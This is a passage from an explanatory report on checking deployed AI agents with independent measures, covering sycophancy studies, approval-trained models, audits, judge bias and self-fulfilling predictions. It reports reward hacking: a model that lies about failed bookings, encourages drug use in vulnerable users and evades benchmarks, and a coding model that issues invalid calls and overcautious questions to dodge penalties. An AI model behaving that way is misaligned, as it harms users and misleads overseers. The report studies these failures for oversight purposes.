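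They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Each figure below is the effect of the flattering version in points on a seven-point scale.

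| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An operator who saw only the last two rows would choose the flattering model in every experiment. But in an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got flattering replies.

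Asking people whether the assistant was fair would not have revealed the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever model they had used.

The experiments had no neutral version. In the live chat, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so the results combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. The experiments also measured intentions rather than what happened to the relationships. Some participants in the live chat may have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise did them no harm. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Together,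 the experiments are good evidence that ratings can favour answers that make people less willing to repair a relationship, but not that this happens with every kind of question.

### What happens when training follows users' reactions

Williams and colleagues had earlier trained a model on ratings from simulated users, a step that Cheng and colleagues did not take with their participants' ratings. Williams's team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved answers more likely, and the cycle repeated.

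Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking service, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to act on urges, such as the urge to use drugs, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded such answers. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, which in the main experiment suggested that users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which contained few or none of the cues that triggered the harm.

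Two attempted remedies also had unwelcome effects. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking service it led the model to replace lies about bookings with subtle attempts to talk users out of booking. These results are a strong reason to keep at least one measure out of training.

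The trained model's explanations weren't much help either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. They used small models and invented users, so we can't infer from the study how often this happens in practice. But they did find that ordinary training on approval can lead to targeting that no one intended.

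There is now some evidence from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming software, trains its Composer model on live user reactions. Cursor can collect reactions, update the model's weights, test the new version and release it within about five hours.

This process produced two faults. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success scored +1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average. An invalid call would score zero because the example was discarded, so Composer had an incentive to issue one. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

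The other fault was harder to see. Composer started to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. Some questions are useful, but the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Operators can look for similar gaps by counting how many cases of each type of action never receive a score.

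Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, who are trying to get things done. That is plausible for broken tool calls, which users can see are useless, but much less so for flattery, which users may reward. In an A/B test, their method raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, though they give no sample sizes or error margins. Edit survival is closer to a real outcome than a rating is. But a bad edit can survive because nobody has noticed it, and the measure is not independent if it is also used to calculate the reward.

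### Why the audited cases have to be random

Experts can estimate failure rates more accurately by reviewing a random sample of conversations than by reviewing those that users complain about, because users don't notice every failure. In the running example, 10 of every 100 honest answers fail, as do 70 of every 100 flattering ones. If every user with a failed honest answer complains, but only a tenth of those with a failed flattering answer notice the failure and complain, complaints reveal 10 honest failures and 7 flattering ones, which makes honesty look slightly worse.

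Tax authorities have the same problem, because they learn little about other returns by auditing suspicious ones. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, in addition to those it selects for likely underpayment. It uses the random audits, not the targeted ones, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to fit one of its main risk scores, so the score can't influence which returns it is fitted to.

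*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) uses the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the audit results arrived a year later. Each method also had to estimate the average underpayment across all returns. The paper repeats the simulation with 20 subsamples of the data.

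| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| The same, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |
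| Random, but weighted towards high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |

The fourth method, which Henderson and colleagues propose, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and samples more heavily from the high groups. Every audited return has a known probability of selection, so inverse propensity weighting makes the estimate right on average. The method found nearly as much money as the greedy method, but its individual estimates varied widely. Counting both bias and spread, a single estimate was typically off by about 31%, compared with about 19% for the greedy method and about 10% for the greedy method with a random tenth.

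Henderson and colleagues still prefer an unbiased estimate, because public agencies need one they can defend. Operators can reliably reduce the spread of the estimates by enlarging a random sample, but auditing more of the cases an agent already favours may not remove the bias.

In their results, the greedy method found the most unpaid tax without deliberate exploration, probably because the returns varied so much from year to year that it kept learning. Random audits helped measure the whole population but did not find more money. They also burden people who did nothing wrong. More than half of the purely random audits led to an adjustment of less than $200.

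### Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

An AI judge can label every conversation in a day, but its errors may favour one kind of answer. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted labels to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's average over a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this form for an average:

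```
estimate      =  (1/N) Σ_j f(X̃_j)  −  (1/n) Σ_i [ f(X_i) − Y_i ]

95% interval  =  estimate  ±  1.96 × √[ Var(f − Y)/n  +  Var(f)/N ]
```

Here, X is a conversation, f(X) is the judge's verdict (1 for solved, 0 for not solved), and Y is the expert's. Experts label n conversations, and the judge alone labels another N, which are marked with a tilde.

Suppose a judge overrates flattering answers and underrates honest ones. Of every 100 flattering answers, 30 solve the problem, and the judge accepts those 30 plus 10 that don't. Of every 100 honest answers, 90 solve the problem, and the judge accepts 80 of those and none of the other 10. For each kind of answer, experts label 200 conversations and the judge labels another 10,000.

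| Method | Flattery: average estimate (standard error) | Honesty: average estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% (0.5 points) | 80% (0.4 points) |
| Experts alone | 30% (3.2 points) | 90% (2.1 points) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% (2.2 points) | 90% (2.2 points) |
| The same, with a tuned weight on the judge | 30% (2.0 points) | 90% (1.6 points) |

The judge alone is very precise and wrong by ten points in each case. For flattery, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 440 expert labels, although the experts supplied only 200. For honesty, the correction gains nothing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the reason in its variance formula for yes-or-no labels:

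```
Var(f − Y)  =  ( share of cases where judge and expert disagree )  −  ( judge's average error )²
```

For both kinds of answer, this is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The experts' verdicts have a variance of 0.21 for flattery, so the judge removes more than half of the uncertainty. For honesty, their variance is also 0.09, so the judge removes none. *PPI++* (2023) deals with such cases by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight chosen from the data, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74 for flattery and 0.49 for honesty, which gives the last row of the table.

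The correction depends on which answers the experts label. If they reviewed only flattering answers, they would find that the judge was ten points too generous. Subtracting ten points from its 80% figure for honest answers would give 70%, which is further from the truth than the original. Operators therefore need experts to label a random sample of each kind of answer.

Operators also can't use the same labels to train the judge and to measure its errors, just as a doubly robust estimate needs a model fixed in advance. When there are too few labels to set some aside, operators can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). It trains several judges, each on part of the labels, and measures each judge's errors on the labels it wasn't trained on.

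Researchers working on language models have begun to adopt these corrections. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a related correction and finds that dividing the human labels carefully between types of response narrows the confidence interval further. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search rankings, where people label single documents but the score covers a whole query. It also checks the method against a live A/B test.

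### What an independent measure can still get wrong

Statistical corrections don't help if the experts share the users' bias. Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so if they accept most of the flattering answers that failed, the result will contain the same error. Agreement among the experts doesn't rule this out, because the same convincing answer can fool them all. Operators can measure this bias by secretly including answers they know are wrong, half flattering and half blunt, among those the experts review, and comparing how often the experts accept each kind.

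AI judges have a similar weakness when they resemble the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behave like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data produced by the judge or a related model, and that this bias is hardest to detect on subjective questions. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not be enough to avoid these biases.

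*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence so that it is about right within many groups of answers at once, such as long answers or those from the judge's own model family. On several sets of human preferences, this reduced bias even in groups that nobody had specified. But the adjustment is designed to help the judge predict which answer a person would prefer, so if people prefer flattery, a better-calibrated judge will predict that preference more accurately.

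Random samples can miss rare harm. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, operators need to check a number of conversations roughly equal to three divided by the harm's frequency. That is about 150 if the harm affects 2% of conversations, but 30,000 if it affects one in 10,000. A single case may also look like an ordinary mistake. As with rare topics in a holdout, operators can sample more heavily where harm seems likely, for example when users mention addiction or say that they rely on the assistant. They may still miss a targeted group that nobody thought of.

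Finally, people may disagree about what the right outcome is. A user who has just lost a parent may want comfort and have no problem to solve. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit's verdicts as a baseline, and acknowledge that these may reflect a particular population's norms. Operators can at least measure how much depends on such disputes. In the running example, 100 honest answers solve 60 more problems than 100 flattering ones but get 10 fewer approvals, so an operator who still prefers flattery has to value one approval more than six solved problems.

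## What if the agent's decisions produce the outcomes that confirm them?

Experts can measure an outcome correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about an agent, because the agent's decision may have caused the outcome. Suppose an assistant predicts which users are unlikely to solve their problem. It agrees with those users to keep them happy and gives everyone else an honest answer. It expects 30% of the users it flatters to succeed, and independent reviewers find that 30% do. With honest answers, 90% of those same users would have succeeded. The reviewers' feedback is unbiased, but the prediction came true because the assistant acted on it.

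An agent's decision can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome at all, as with the applicants whom the lender refused.

### Best on its own data or best overall

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. They define two standards for a model that people act on:

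```
stable     θ_S  minimises  E[ loss(Z; θ) ]  over θ,  with Z drawn from D(θ_S)
optimal    θ_O  minimises  E[ loss(Z; θ) ]  over θ,  with Z drawn from D(θ)
```

Here, θ is the model's parameters, Z is a case and its outcome, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we evaluate each model on the data it would produce.

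Suppose a group of applicants defaults 20% of the time at a high interest rate and 10% of the time at a low one, and a bank charges the high rate if it predicts a default risk above 15%. If the bank predicts 20%, it charges the high rate and 20% default, and if it predicts 10%, it charges the low rate and 10% default. Both predictions are stable and perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the second. A bank that predicts 20% can retrain forever on the resulting data without discovering that a prediction of 10% would also come true.

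Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point close to the optimum if the loss function is well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model does. The bank's cut-off breaks the second condition, because raising the prediction from 14.9% to 15.1% doubles the default rate. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal.

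An optimal model can also be unstable. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either −1 or 1, the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% when X is 1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens only 77% of the time. The stable model would therefore do better on a calibration check, but the optimal model has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the outcomes more predictable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

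An optimal model may still be bad for the people it makes predictions about, because "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. If an extreme interest rate made 95% of applicants default, a bank that predicted 95% and charged that rate would have a squared error of 0.0475. It would predict better than either of the other banks because it drove nearly all its customers into default.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

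van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a hospital could harm patients with a model that keeps passing its accuracy checks. In their hypothetical example, the hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who don't.

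Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive that long if all receive radiotherapy and 20 if none do.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
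| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a better outlook than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups, which raises the AUC, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients die.

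Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. In both groups, the outcome is possible but not certain. The AUC stays the same or rises if the treatment never makes the outcome less likely, and falls if the treatment always makes it less likely. The new policy does harm when it withdraws a treatment that helps a group or introduces one that hurts it.

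When the model predicts survival and doctors treat the patients most likely to survive, a change in AUC therefore has a different meaning depending on what they did before:

| Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |

Every entry reverses when the model predicts something unwanted, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the patients at highest risk. If they previously treated no one and the treatment prevents heart attacks, the model's AUC falls because the treatment works. If a hospital then withdrew the model for poor accuracy, heart attacks would rise again. The table is only a guide outside this simple setting, since van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and more varied earlier treatment practices to future work. In their simulations, a policy could cause harm while the AUC rose,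 even without extreme treatment effects.

Calibration gives a better warning, at least at first. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive once the hospital stops treating them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if it changes no treatment that affects outcomes. Lost calibration can therefore show that the model's use changed outcomes, though not whether it improved them. But many operators would respond by retraining. The new model would predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would now be calibrated and would stay that way.

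Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to choose at random which clinicians can use the model, then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups. A holdout set for a risk score, as in the pre-eclampsia example, also provides outcomes that the score has not affected.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest die because doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects medical knowledge. Suppose a warning sign appears in 17 of every 100 patients who would recover. If doctors withdraw life support from everyone with the sign, all 17 die, and according to the records the sign has never been wrong.

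In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts how many patients who died after cardiac arrest might have recovered. The experts reviewed 1,431 deaths from one registry. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and the rest died from organ failure or another arrest. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital with continued life support. However, the median estimate was below 1%, and all the experts reviewing a case put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. These estimates are opinions, given by experts who knew that the patients had died. Some of the experts' experience may also come from hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses.

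Outcomes from places where doctors don't withdraw life support are better evidence. *Neurophysiological and neuroradiological test for early poor outcome* reports on 346 patients in the Italian study ProNeCA. A test of the brain's response to nerve stimulation, a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity each gave no false alarms, and together they identified 61% of the patients with poor outcomes. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither ProNeCA nor a South Korean registry found false alarms for any recommended pair of warning signs. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in such places may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

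Goetze and colleagues followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome. Single early signs were unreliable. Of the patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 tested in the first week had no pupil or corneal reflexes, compared with 1 of 33 by the second week. No patient with two or more warning signs at that point did well, but with so few recoveries, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

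The study excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, which could have made the signs look more or less reliable than they are. Those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care, which is some reassurance that doctors were not routinely giving up on patients who would have recovered. Together, the studies support relying on combinations of signs much more than acting on a single sign in the first week. Yet Goetze and colleagues note that most withdrawals happen three to ten days after the arrest.

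A prediction can also be right at first and become outdated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that denies patients ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines later improve, some of these patients might do well on ECMO, but the hospital will have no recent cases that show this.

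### Records that follow the patrols

Police record more crime where they patrol, so they can confirm a prediction without causing any crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, a program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of that colour. The share of balls in an area's colour is therefore the program's estimate of that area's share of the crime.

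If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a value that depends on early luck and the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the program ends up sending nearly every patrol to B, which has only 52% of the crime. B's records grow slightly faster, which brings it more patrols, and those patrols produce still more records.

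Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to the area's current share of patrols. If p is an area's share of patrols and λ its crime rate, the program then keeps records at these rates:

```
area A:   p_A · λ_A · ( 1 − p_A )  =  p_A · p_B · λ_A
area B:   p_B · λ_B · ( 1 − p_B )  =  p_A · p_B · λ_B
```

The factor p_A · p_B is the same for both areas, so the records grow in proportion to the crime rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and each area has a 10% crime rate. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine for each. Discarding records this way has the same effect as inverse propensity weighting.

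Crimes reported by residents don't depend on patrols, but adding them to the data reduces the problem without eliminating it. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, to compare the area with the most recorded drug crime and a randomly chosen one. The high-crime area should have received 61% of patrols, but the urn model sent it 100% when it used only crimes found by officers. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives about 66%. With the correction, the simulations came close to the right share. When applied to PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction moved predictions towards the right ratio, but they remained noisy.

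The correction works only if officers find the same proportion of crimes wherever they go. If they search more thoroughly in A and find twice the proportion there, the corrected records will still overstate A's crime relative to B's by a factor of two. Operators need data from outside the police to detect this.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac used such data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crimes, which included both arrests and reports that led to no arrest, and compared the results with an estimate of where people used drugs. They made the estimate by combining a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population based on census data, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although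 the survey found similar rates of drug use across races.

Survey answers can be wrong too, but a patrol doesn't change them the way it changes police records. The Markup (2021) points out a larger limitation: the study didn't use predictions that any police force had received. It shows what the algorithm would do with Oakland's records, not how much a deployed system changed policing.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

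Denying bail hides outcomes in the same way as refusing loans. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied whether an algorithm could make bail decisions better than judges, but they could see whether defendants committed crimes only if a judge had released them. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released would risk hidden confounding, since judges may consider things that the data omit, such as gang membership.

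If the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the records show whether jailing that person would have prevented a crime. But if the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, there is no record of what that person would have done if free. Courts had assigned defendants more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency, so Kleinberg and colleagues used this accidental randomisation to address the problem, as the hiring study had done.

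Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 commit a crime, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 do. The algorithm picks the ten it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and the records show that six of them committed a crime. We can therefore calculate from recorded outcomes alone that jailing those ten would have left 80 people free, of whom 12 committed a crime, three fewer than among the strict judge's 80.

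The difference between the judges also gives an estimate for the defendants they disagree about:

```
crime rate near the margin of release  =  ( 18 − 15 ) / ( 90 − 80 )  =  30%
```

Besides random assignment, this estimate requires two conditions: the choice of judge must affect crime only through the decision to release, and the lenient judge must release everyone the strict one would. If the strict judge is easier on drug offences, the second condition fails. Even when both conditions hold, 30% is an average for defendants near the margin and can't be extended to the ten whom even the lenient judge jails. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses differences in leniency to compare Black and white defendants at this margin.

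A single agent that applies one rule to everybody provides no such variation. Operators can create it by running two versions with different cut-offs and assigning cases to them at random. If one version lends to applicants with credit scores above 600 and the other to those above 580, the operators will learn how people between 580 and 600 repay, but nothing about people below 580.

### What ordinary logs can reveal about a prediction's effect

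Operators who can't randomise may still be able to measure how a prediction affects its outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when this is possible. The aim is to estimate the average outcome for people with features x if the system gave them a prediction ŷ, whether or not it would normally do so.

If the system always gives the same prediction for the same features, the log generally can't show whether its predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose the system always predicts 2x from a feature x, and the average outcome is 3x. The average might be 3x whatever the system predicts, or it might be x plus the prediction. Both explanations fit the log equally well. But if a new model always predicted zero, the average outcome would be 3x under the first explanation and x under the second.

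Adding random noise to predictions can detect feedback because it separates the two explanations. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify two conditions under which feedback can be detected without randomness. One is that predictions fall into separate categories while the features affect the outcome smoothly. If a bank labels everyone with a credit score below 600 "high risk", a jump in defaults at 600 probably comes from the label, because applicants at 599 and 601 are otherwise nearly identical. The other is that the prediction model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If that relationship is a straight line but the predictions and outcomes have bumps in the same places, the predictions probably caused the bumps in the outcomes.

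Both methods need a record of each prediction, which many systems don't keep. They also rest on assumptions about the direct relationship that can't be fully confirmed from the log. For example, if another lender uses the same cut-off of 600, its decisions could cause the jump. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and that the mix of people stays the same. An assistant that gradually changes what its users ask about would violate the second assumption.

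A routine model update can provide another clue. If the outcome changes by α per unit change in the prediction, outcomes should change most for the people whose predictions changed most. If an update lowers one group's predicted default risk from 25% to 15%, and the group's actual default rate falls by five points while other groups' rates stay the same, that suggests an α of 0.5. But the group may already have been getting safer, which could be why the new model lowered its prediction. Introducing the update for a random half of applicants would separate these explanations.

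Detection in live systems is less developed than the theory. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) lists more versatile tests as future research, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses detection in continuous data streams, which can also drift for reasons unrelated to the predictions. The cardiac-arrest studies of 2025 and 2026 examine real decisions, but they depend on expert judgement or on finding patients whose treatment did not follow the prognosis.

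The direction of an effect matters as much as its existence. The 2023 review discusses a school early-warning system that predicts which students will drop out. If the warnings lead to useful help, flagged students should be less likely to drop out than similar students who were not flagged. A school that checked only whether flagged students dropped out more often than others could not tell whether the warnings helped, did nothing, or discouraged students and so caused the dropouts they predicted.

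## How should the results be combined into a verdict?

One result rarely identifies the problem. Suppose operators override single answers and find that honest ones score 30 points lower than flattering ones. The feedback may be biased, months of flattery may have shaped users' reactions, or flattery may really be best. Operators need a second result that would differ depending on which explanation is true. The table lists the main patterns of results for one kind of situation, judged by outcomes the operators chose beforehand.

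| What the checks find | Diagnosis | Nearest rival | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative wins on approval and on the independent measure, though the agent expected it to lose | Wrong belief about an untried action | The usual action is best, and the alternative won only because it was new | Give the same users the alternative for months and see whether its lead lasts |
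| The usual action wins on approval, as the agent expected, but loses on the independent measure | Biased feedback | Self-produced outcomes: users have got used to the usual action | Hold out whole users until their approval levels off |
| The usual action wins when operators override single answers but loses when they hold out users for months | Self-produced outcomes | The usual action is best, and dissatisfied users left the holdout | Count everyone originally assigned, including those who left |
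| No tested alternative beats the usual action by more than a set margin on the independent measure, even after users adapt | Genuinely optimal, within that margin and among those alternatives | Wrong belief about an alternative nobody tested | Ask outsiders to suggest alternatives and test the most promising |
| The results can't exclude a worthwhile gain, or the checks disagree for no known reason | Undecided | Genuinely optimal | Run a test large enough to rule out a gain above the margin |

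More than one diagnosis can apply. Suppose approval of honest answers climbs from 40% to 65% during a long holdout and then levels off, below the 70% for flattery, even though honest answers solve far more problems. Flattery had lowered approval of honest answers by shaping users' expectations, but the feedback is also biased, so an agent trained on approval would go back to flattering.

### Which checks to run first

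Operators should begin with checks that users never notice, because these can show which of the expensive ones are unnecessary.

| Step | Cost and risk | When it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the log for calibration and untried actions | Staff time | Always |
| 2. Question a copy of the agent and vary its inputs | Computing time; little risk if the copy stays isolated | When the log shows actions that the agent rarely or never takes |
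| 3. Have experts review a random sample of usual answers | Expert time | When approval may differ from the outcome that matters |
| 4. Compare earlier versions, outages and other accidental variation | Staff time; hidden confounding may mislead | When the agent's behaviour has varied for reasons unrelated to its users |
| 5. Override single answers at random | Some users get worse answers | When the agent will face many more such decisions and one bad answer does little harm |
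| 6. Hold out whole users or groups | Months of delay; some people get worse service throughout | When users may have adapted, or steps 3 and 5 disagree |

The third step can sometimes settle the question without an experiment. If experts review 150 random answers and every one solved the user's problem, the failure rate is probably below 2%, so no alternative could gain more than two points on that outcome. If flattery solves only 30% of problems, an alternative could do much better, which is a reason to continue.

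Random overrides can quickly make up for the approval they lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that honesty would earn ten percentage points more approval than flattery, and otherwise it would earn ten points less. Testing 134 honest answers loses about 11 approvals on average. The test detects a real advantage 80% of the time, so it gains an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 approvals per later conversation and makes up the loss after about 1,300 of them.

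Long holdouts are harder to justify. The better reason for them is slow adaptation, which reverses the result in the running example. Interference between users is a weaker reason, because *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows that, on the platforms it models, an ordinary test keeps its nominal false-alarm rate if the change is "sign-consistent", meaning that it pushes in the same direction throughout. An alarm from such a test may therefore not need group-level confirmation.

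Operators can stop testing once no remaining result would change what they do. If flattery fails so many users that operators would replace it whatever the cause, they can override it first and diagnose the agent afterwards.

### When operators can't randomise

Epidemiologists often study exposures that they can't ethically assign. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) describes several substitutes for a randomised trial. One is to compare populations that differ because of an accident or a change in policy. Another is to use a negative control, such as an outcome that the exposure can't plausibly affect but the suspected biases would.

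Suppose hospitals adopted an assistant that recommends drug doses, some earlier than others, and patients at the early adopters did better. The operators could compare how many patients arrived with broken bones, which the assistant can't have influenced. If the early adopters had fewer of those too, their patients probably differed from the start. When such comparisons leave a wide range of possible effects, the verdict has to be "undecided". The hospitals can still act on that verdict, for example by requiring a doctor's approval whenever the assistant departs from standard doses.

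### How much one positive result proves

Suppose operators think there is a 10% chance that their agent is stuck. They run a check that raises an alarm for 80% of stuck agents and 5% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16:

```
odds after an alarm  =  odds before  ×  P(alarm | stuck) / P(alarm | healthy)

first alarm      1 : 9   ×  16   =    16 : 9    →   64%
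second alarm    16 : 9   ×  16   =   256 : 9    →   97%
```

After one alarm, there is still a 36% chance that the agent is healthy. If the first check raises no alarm, the chance that it is stuck falls from 10% to about 2%.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) apply the same rule to commercial experiments in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. They use half the nominal false-alarm rate, because a two-sided test produces half its false alarms in each direction and only an improvement counts as a success. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, the first alarm would raise the probability to 78%.

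The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If it is 1% instead of 10%, one alarm raises it to 14% and two raise it to 72%. Kohavi and colleagues say that companies with many past experiments can estimate the starting probability from their own success rates. Operators could use the share of earlier tests in which a neglected alternative turned out to be better.

The calculation also assumes 80% power, which small tests don't have. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to one web page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to another. The p-value was 0.009, but they estimate the test's power at about 3%. They calculate that at that power, a significant result would be false 63% of the time even if a third of such changes worked.

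### When two checks share a flaw

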